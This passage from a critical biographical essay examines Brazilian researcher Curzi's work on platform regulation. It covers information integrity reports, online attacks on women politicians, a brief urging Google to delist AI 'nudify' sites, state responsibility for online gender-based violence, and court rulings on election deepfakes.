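The speakers showed how different the four are. The Brazilian bill dealt with transparency, a duty of care and systemic risk, meaning harm from how a platform is designed and run. China's rules protect children, older people and delivery workers from certain uses of algorithms, but also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and prevent controversy. India had just authorized a government unit to label online content about the central government's business as false. Anita Gurumurthy, director of the Indian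 organization IT for Change, considered this the most worrying change to the country's rules.

Near the end of the session, Gurumurthy argued that a uniform global standard would force some countries to adopt rules they could not enforce. Curzi agreed and said the coalition had tried to write its framework from a "relativist" rather than a universalist perspective. She added that human rights must themselves be open to criticism because rich countries can dominate how people understand them, and that uniform ideas could be used against the sovereignty of the Global South.

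This is hard to reconcile with the coalition's founding idea, which comes from universal human rights. A government that wants to suppress controversy could make the same appeal to sovereignty, and a participant from Türkiye had already warned that authoritarian governments would use platform rules for their own ends. Curzi may have meant only that poorer countries should not have to copy European law, which is much easier to defend. Her remark was brief, and she didn't say which rights should vary or by how much.

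She also argued that regulation had to address competition, because the largest technology companies are richer than most of the countries they operate in. Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar who had worked on the Glossary, went further, saying that the new laws relied on audits, checklists and other procedures that make the companies' power look legitimate without changing their business model. She added that the laws did little to address the companies' use of labor and natural resources. Her criticism also applies to much of the coalition's 2022 paper, since audits and disclosure were central to it.

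### Information integrity

The next report, *Platform responsibilities for information integrity* (Belli, Curzi and colleagues, 2024), partly addressed that criticism. It examines "information integrity", a term that the UN and Brazil's government had begun to use in their work against disinformation. The term roughly means that the information people receive is accurate, reliable and open to different voices.

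The ten authors point out that even the UN has defined the term in two ways. A 2023 policy brief from the Secretary-General refers to the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information, while the UN's Global Principles of 2024 describe a pluralistic information space that supports human rights. The authors also warn that governments could use the term to justify censorship, and report the criticism that it reflects Western concerns. They respond by connecting it to existing research on how platforms make money and decide what people see.

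Much of their advice is about limiting how far posts spread rather than removing them. They advise platforms to depend less on advertising that rewards attention, assess their effects on human rights, and use "circuit breakers" that stop a suspect post from spreading while someone reviews it. Such a delay can also do damage, because a true report of fraud held back on the eve of an election might be useless two days later.

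For governments, the report recommends algorithm audits, blocking mergers that entrench the largest companies, and splitting up parts of those companies. It also suggests making platforms share revenue with news publishers and giving users more control over recommendations. Universities and civil society groups would contribute research, digital literacy courses and local fact-checking networks. The authors don't rank these proposals or estimate their cost, so a ministry with a small staff would get little help deciding where to start.

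Belli and colleagues are also less careful about censorship when discussing Brazil. One rule of the country's Superior Electoral Court makes platforms liable if they do not immediately remove certain content during elections, including hate speech and threats to democracy. Another lets the court suspend accounts and order the removal of future identical copies. They present these rules as ways to protect elections. Elsewhere they say that any restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate, but they don't apply that test here.

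Curzi presented the report in Riyadh on 19 December 2024, in a session held jointly with the dynamic coalition on internet rights and principles. She also discussed her article on gender and information integrity. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 DCPR Information Integrity* (2024), she called for breaking up media monopolies and giving communities a larger part in producing information and governing platforms. She also wanted platforms to work with marginalized groups and address the role of algorithms in spreading hate speech.

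### How much influence the coalition has had

The coalition's strongest claims of influence concern the Council of Europe, the human rights organization based in Strasbourg. The coalition says that many elements of its 2015 recommendations on platforms' terms of service reappear in the Council's 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, and that the Council's later guidance on content moderation quotes several coalition publications. Belli told the mailing list that this guidance took "considerable inspiration" from the 2015 text. Even if these claims are right, Curzi deserves little of the credit, because the coalition published this work before she became a coordinator.

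There is less evidence of influence for the papers from her own period. Oli Bird of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the 2022 paper "really useful", but he was an invited speaker at its launch and did not say that Ofcom had used it. At the same session, a UNESCO official said that transparency was already a key element of the draft UNESCO was about to publish for consultation. The coalition's submission therefore cannot be the reason transparency was in the draft, though it may have affected later wording.

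## The University of Virginia and the work of 2024 to 2026

When Curzi presented the coalition's report in Riyadh, she was already a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab (DTD Lab), where her fellowship ran from 2024 to 2026. The lab has ties to the university's Karsh Institute of Democracy, which describes it as a collaboration across the university on how digital technology can challenge or strengthen democratic institutions. A university research program funds the lab, whose seven faculty leads come from fields including law, data science, commerce and media studies.

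The fellowship also gave Curzi an American audience for Brazilian platform law. During the 2024 dispute between Elon Musk, the owner of X, and a Brazilian judge, she wrote in The Conversation that Brazil's attempt to balance free speech with platform regulation had become politicized. After Donald Trump's election that November, she warned in an interview that Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, might disclose Brazilian traffic data to the US government.

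The fellowship has since ended. By November 2026, the Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Research Fellows* page no longer listed her, and the DTD Lab now calls her a research affiliate. No public source gives her main post as of December 2026, but it is probably her professorship at FGV Direito Rio, which her biographies still listed in February and May 2026.

Those biographies also list her FGV research and diversity posts as current, although the posts seemed to have ended in 2024. The February biography is in an FGV publication, so she may have kept or resumed them. The May biography is weaker evidence because it also describes a project dated 2023–2025 as current.

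### Events on gender and technology

The lab held ten 75-minute online events called "Gender & Tech" between April 2025 and May 2026. The first was on digital colonialism, and the others in 2025 covered data governance, platform governance, "technocapitalism" and environmental justice, data work and political participation, and trans-inclusive technology governance. The 2026 events covered disinformation and political extremism, digital transformation, immigration and "techno-authoritarianism", and possible AI futures. The lab's page on Curzi lists all ten but names no partners and does not indicate whether she organized, moderated or spoke at them.

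In February 2025, the two groups she was affiliated with, the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility and the lab, held a roundtable in Taipei at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The roundtable covered online violence against women, queer people and people of color in politics. Coalition members also met with UNESCO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to discuss information integrity and platform governance.

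### Four ways of attacking women in politics

A few months before the roundtable, in November 2024, Curzi had published a preprint on the same subject, *Gender and Online Politics*, with three researchers from FGV's Media and Democracy project: Fernanda de Souza Gomes, Giullia Marques Thomaz Ferreira and Hana Mesquita Amaral Figueira. They looked for recurring strategies in online attacks on women politicians.

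They pooled comments and posts from four of the project's own reports. One was about six left-wing congresswomen facing disciplinary proceedings, and another about the early campaign for mayor of São Paulo. The other two followed reactions to Anielle Franco, the minister for racial equality, when she spoke of "environmental racism" after floods in Rio de Janeiro and later sought specific help for vulnerable groups during the floods in Rio Grande do Sul. The pool held 2,316 items. The researchers discarded 1,123 as irrelevant to their question and sorted the remaining 1,193 by hand into four categories:

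| Strategy | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Gendered disinformation | False or misleading claims that rely on gender stereotypes |
| Belittling | Mockery, irony and condescension meant to discredit a woman politician |
| Dehumanization | Racist or misogynist hate speech that denies a woman's humanity or her right to be in politics |
| Fetishization | Comments that reduce a woman to her appearance or treat her as a commodity |

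Mockery was prominent in the material on both Franco and the São Paulo race. This matters for designing moderation because a sarcastic comment with a laughing emoji may contain no term that a word list would catch. MonitorA's method would have missed many such comments.

Some of the classification is open to dispute. The main nickname for Marta Suplicy, a former mayor of São Paulo, was "Martaxa", after two taxes she introduced. The researchers discuss it as an example of belittling women, but a man who introduced the same taxes might have been given a similar nickname. The jokes that used gender stereotypes are better evidence of such belittling.

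The four reports cannot show how common such abuse is, because the team chose episodes that had already attracted wide attention. In the congresswomen's case, most of the YouTube comments supported them. Franco's first post was on X, but the team studied Instagram instead because X had closed the channel researchers used to collect replies.

### Information integrity and advertising

In the same period, Curzi continued the coalition's work on information integrity. Bot Populi published a short essay by her on 17 December 2024, two days before the Riyadh session. This essay is probably the article on gender and information integrity that she discussed there.

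Curzi and others published a longer article in the law journal Revista Direito GV in August 2026, on information integrity and platforms' responsibility for digital advertising. Neither the lab nor the coalition names the co-authors in its announcement. According to the lab's summary, Curzi and the co-authors argue that business models based on algorithmic ranking can damage the integrity of public debate. They want platforms to be transparent, accountable and open to outside observation.

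Advertising is one of the easier cases for holding platforms liable. A platform is paid to show an advertisement and can review it first, so it has less excuse than it would for one of millions of ordinary posts. The Supreme Federal Court had already taken this view in its 2025 ruling on Article 19. Liability for ranking is harder to justify, since ranking also determines the reach of posts that nobody paid for and no employee approved.

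### The brief on "nudify" sites

In January 2026, Curzi turned her attention to "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people, usually without their consent. This form of abuse had barely featured in her doctoral research. X's chatbot Grok had just drawn international criticism for producing such images. On 12 January, Curzi published an opinion article in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo with a headline about companies profiting from the digital sexualization of women and children.

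A month later, *Desindexação de Sites de “Nudify” pelo Google* (Curzi, Nunes and dos Santos, 2026), written with Walter Gaspar, called on Google to remove these sites from its search results. Curzi devised the study, wrote the text and worked on the data analysis with José Luiz Nunes. Yasmin Cristina Gonçalves dos Santos made the charts, and Gaspar handled revision and design.

They used data from Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is relative to its own peak, to examine searches for "nudify" in Brazil over the five years to 13 February 2026. The index was zero until July 2023, when it reached 32. It rose to 93 in the spring of 2025 and to its maximum of 100 in the week of 28 December 2025. Google also labeled many related searches as growing suddenly.

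These figures show that interest grew, but give little indication of how many people were involved. An index of 100 could represent a few thousand searches or a few million, and a zero means only that Google had no data to show. The December peak came as the Grok scandal was breaking, so some searchers may have wanted to know what the word meant. Curzi and colleagues reply that many related searches were for free versions or apps, which suggests that people intended to use them. This answers the objection well for the five years as a whole, but doesn't explain the peak.

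The brief also contains errors. Its summary gives May 2025 as the peak, with an index of 67, which contradicts the analysis. It describes Portuguese search terms as dominant, but by its own count 22 of the 35 terms were in English, eight in Portuguese and five mixed. It also gives the Portuguese terms as 37.1% of the total, but they make up 22.9%.

The brief cites separate evidence of harm from the Brazilian organization SaferNet, which in 2025 identified 173 victims of sexual deepfakes in schools across ten states. All were female students or teachers.

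Curzi and colleagues then argue that Google has a responsibility even though it does not host the sites, because people without technical knowledge find them through its search engine. They point to data protection law, since the services process people's photographs without a valid legal basis. They also cite a 2025 law that increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice. A new statute on children's online safety, which took effect in March 2026, requires technology services likely to attract minors to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation.

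Their most practical argument draws on Google's own rules, under which the company already removes intimate images from its search results when victims ask and delists sites that mainly host sexual exploitation. A nudify site may not host intimate images of victims, but its purpose is to create them. Curzi and colleagues conclude that delisting such sites would be a proportionate way to reduce risk and would not censor lawful content.

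This is persuasive for a site that does nothing else, but less so for their proposal that Google use automated filters, based on a page's text and metadata, to keep similar sites out of search results. A poorly designed filter could also hide news reports, advice for victims or the brief itself, the kind of error that affected Lola Aronovich's blog. Delisting would not affect the messaging services and apps that the brief identifies as other routes to these tools.

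The Brazilian government soon made similar demands. On 1 April 2026, the Attorney General's Office gave Google five days to delist more than 40 links and install filters against similar sites, according to Particle.news' *Brazil’s AGU Gives Google 5 Days to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Sites*. In August, the Ministry of Justice asked the Federal Police and the data protection authority, ANPD, to investigate and block 80 sites that SaferNet had found, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Ministry Moves to Block AI Deepfake Nude Sites* (2026). The April demand closely resembles two of the brief's recommendations, but the brief may not have prompted it, since the subject was already on the government's agenda because of Grok.

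Curzi's coalition also submitted a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The comment, filed in case 2026-021-IG-RA, addressed policies for AI-generated sexualized content. Its authorship is not given in the coalition's annual report.

### From algorithms to state responsibility

While the nudify brief covers what a company should do, Curzi's article *Algoritmos como instituições da violência de gênero online* ("Algorithms as institutions of online gender-based violence") examines whether Brazil itself breaks international law by leaving platforms largely unregulated. She published it under the name Mendonça on 20 May 2026.

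She begins with a theory by Ricardo Mendonça, Fernando Filgueiras and Virgílio Almeida, who treat algorithms as political institutions. In their theory, people learn from institutions what behavior is appropriate for someone in their position. A recommendation system has a similar effect when it sorts users into groups and shows each group the content predicted to hold their attention. A teenager who watches one video mocking feminists might be shown ten more and come to regard such contempt as normal. This can happen even if none of the system's instructions mention gender.

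She then relies on a 2024 study for evidence that platforms profit from misogyny. NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, examined 76,300 YouTube videos and identified 137 misogynist channels with 3.9 billion views between them. Of these channels, 80% had some way of making money and 52% carried advertisements placed by YouTube, so the company had a financial interest in at least some of them. Curzi also cites a test in which researchers reported 79 hateful videos to YouTube, which restricted only one, but that test concerned India and the United States.

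Curzi argues that the companies' duties under the UN Guiding Principles, on which the coalition also bases its work, could include regular assessments of how a platform's algorithm affects women and Black people. She concedes that the principles are not binding and that companies can publish reports while changing little. She therefore turns to the state, which has a duty to protect people from abuses by companies.

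Two treaties bind Brazil to that duty. One is CEDAW, the UN convention on discrimination against women. Its expert committee has interpreted it since 1992 as covering gender-based violence, and since 2017 as covering violence through digital technology. The other is the 1994 Belém do Pará Convention, an inter-American treaty on violence against women. Both require states to exercise due diligence by taking reasonable steps to prevent, investigate and remedy violence by private individuals.

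The last step in the argument is state responsibility. The UN's International Law Commission holds that a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. Curzi's main precedent is the case of Maria da Penha, a victim of domestic violence, in which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 2001 that Brazil had violated the Belém do Pará Convention by tolerating such violence. Curzi argues that Brazil's failure to regulate platforms, despite evidence that their algorithms systematically produce abuse, could be a similar violation. She regards the original Article 19 as part of the problem because it made victims pay for slow court cases.

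Curzi frames this last step as a question of attribution, but breach would be harder to show. Brazil would be answering for the inaction of its own Congress and agencies, not for YouTube's conduct, and that inaction is plainly attributable to the state. A breach would exist only if the treaties required a particular measure and Brazil failed to take it.

Curzi herself raises the main objection, which is that the authorities in the earlier cases knew of a concrete risk to identifiable victims, while online abuse is diffuse and passes through the systems of global companies that are often outside Brazil's jurisdiction. She asks how much a state must know before its inaction becomes unlawful, and replies that the scale of the abuse is now well documented. Her reply addresses the state's knowledge only in general terms, without identifying the victims or establishing that regulation would have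 protected them.

She also acknowledges that the data, though consistent with the theory that algorithms amplify gender hierarchies, do not prove it conclusively. Her argument about the state therefore starts from a theory that she treats as unproven.

A narrower claim would be easier to win. Suppose a city councillor repeatedly reports death threats to the police and to a platform, and neither acts. She is identifiable, the authorities know about the danger, and she can show that they failed her without a theory of algorithms. Her case would fit the precedents well, but it would probably lead to better policing and complaint procedures before it led to regulation of recommendation systems.

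Brazil has also become more active in regulating platforms. Curzi describes the 2025 ruling on Article 19 as partial compliance with the treaties and says the country still lacks comprehensive legislation. She does not discuss two 2026 decrees that impose duties on internet platforms, including a duty of care. ANPD's plan on gov.br was to monitor compliance with them in June and July. The decrees do not excuse earlier failures, but they make it harder to describe Brazil's present position as an omission. The question is now whether its rules are adequate and enforced.

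Curzi looks favorably on a draft inter-American model law that would make platforms liable if they did not remove online gender-based violence within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. She warns that enforcement would be difficult, but does not consider how often platforms would delete lawful criticism to meet that deadline. She also says in the article that misogynist speech may be restricted when it leads to real and imminent harm, a test that a moderator would struggle to apply in two days.

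### The 2026 book

The article draws repeatedly on Curzi's 2026 book, *Violência de gênero online*, which shares its main title with the thesis. Lumen Juris published the book with a preface by the Supreme Federal Court justice Cármen Lúcia.

The first of its four parts develops the concept of online gender-based violence and traces its recognition in the UN and inter-American human rights systems. The second covers private control over online speech and the history of intermediary liability, from broad immunity through self-regulation to duties of care. In the third, Curzi examines hate speech, coordinated attacks, gendered disinformation and political violence in Brazil, and presents online gender-based violence as a systemic risk. The last part is about techno-silencing. It has chapters on hiding legitimate speech, amplifying hate and making conversation impossible, and ends with the regulation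 of recommendation systems.

Curzi built the thesis around eight interviews and the companies' announcements, whereas the book traces how the law developed and what forms abuse takes. The book also updates the legal account, since she finished the thesis eighteen months before the ruling on Article 19. Her May 2026 article cites the book for its assessment of that decision.

### Comments in the press

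In 2026, Curzi often commented in the press on rules that were new or did not yet exist. She called on Brazil's Central Bank to act against people who use Pix, the country's instant payment system, to harass women through messages attached to transfers. The DTD Lab reports that she proposed tracking and blocking offensive terms. This would block insults but miss threats that contain no offensive words, such as a man sending his former partner one centavo with the message "I know where you work".

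In September she commented on a case about AI in that year's elections. Richter (2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*) had reported in March that the Superior Electoral Court was restricting altered images and voices of candidates. Candidate Flávio Bolsonaro's party then showed an AI-generated video of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, at its convention. On 1 September the court declined to punish the party. The majority held that a deepfake must be realistic and plausible (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*). The rapporteur, Nunes Marques, also found that the video was not illegal early campaigning (InfoMoney, 2026, *TSE rejeita multar Flávio por uso de imagem de Bolsonaro*).

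Curzi called the judgment the court's first signal of how it would apply its rules, but warned that such subjective criteria could create uncertainty and more litigation. The vote supports her concern. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the judges split four to three over a single video. The realism test would also work poorly for the fake nude images in her February brief, because such images can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake.
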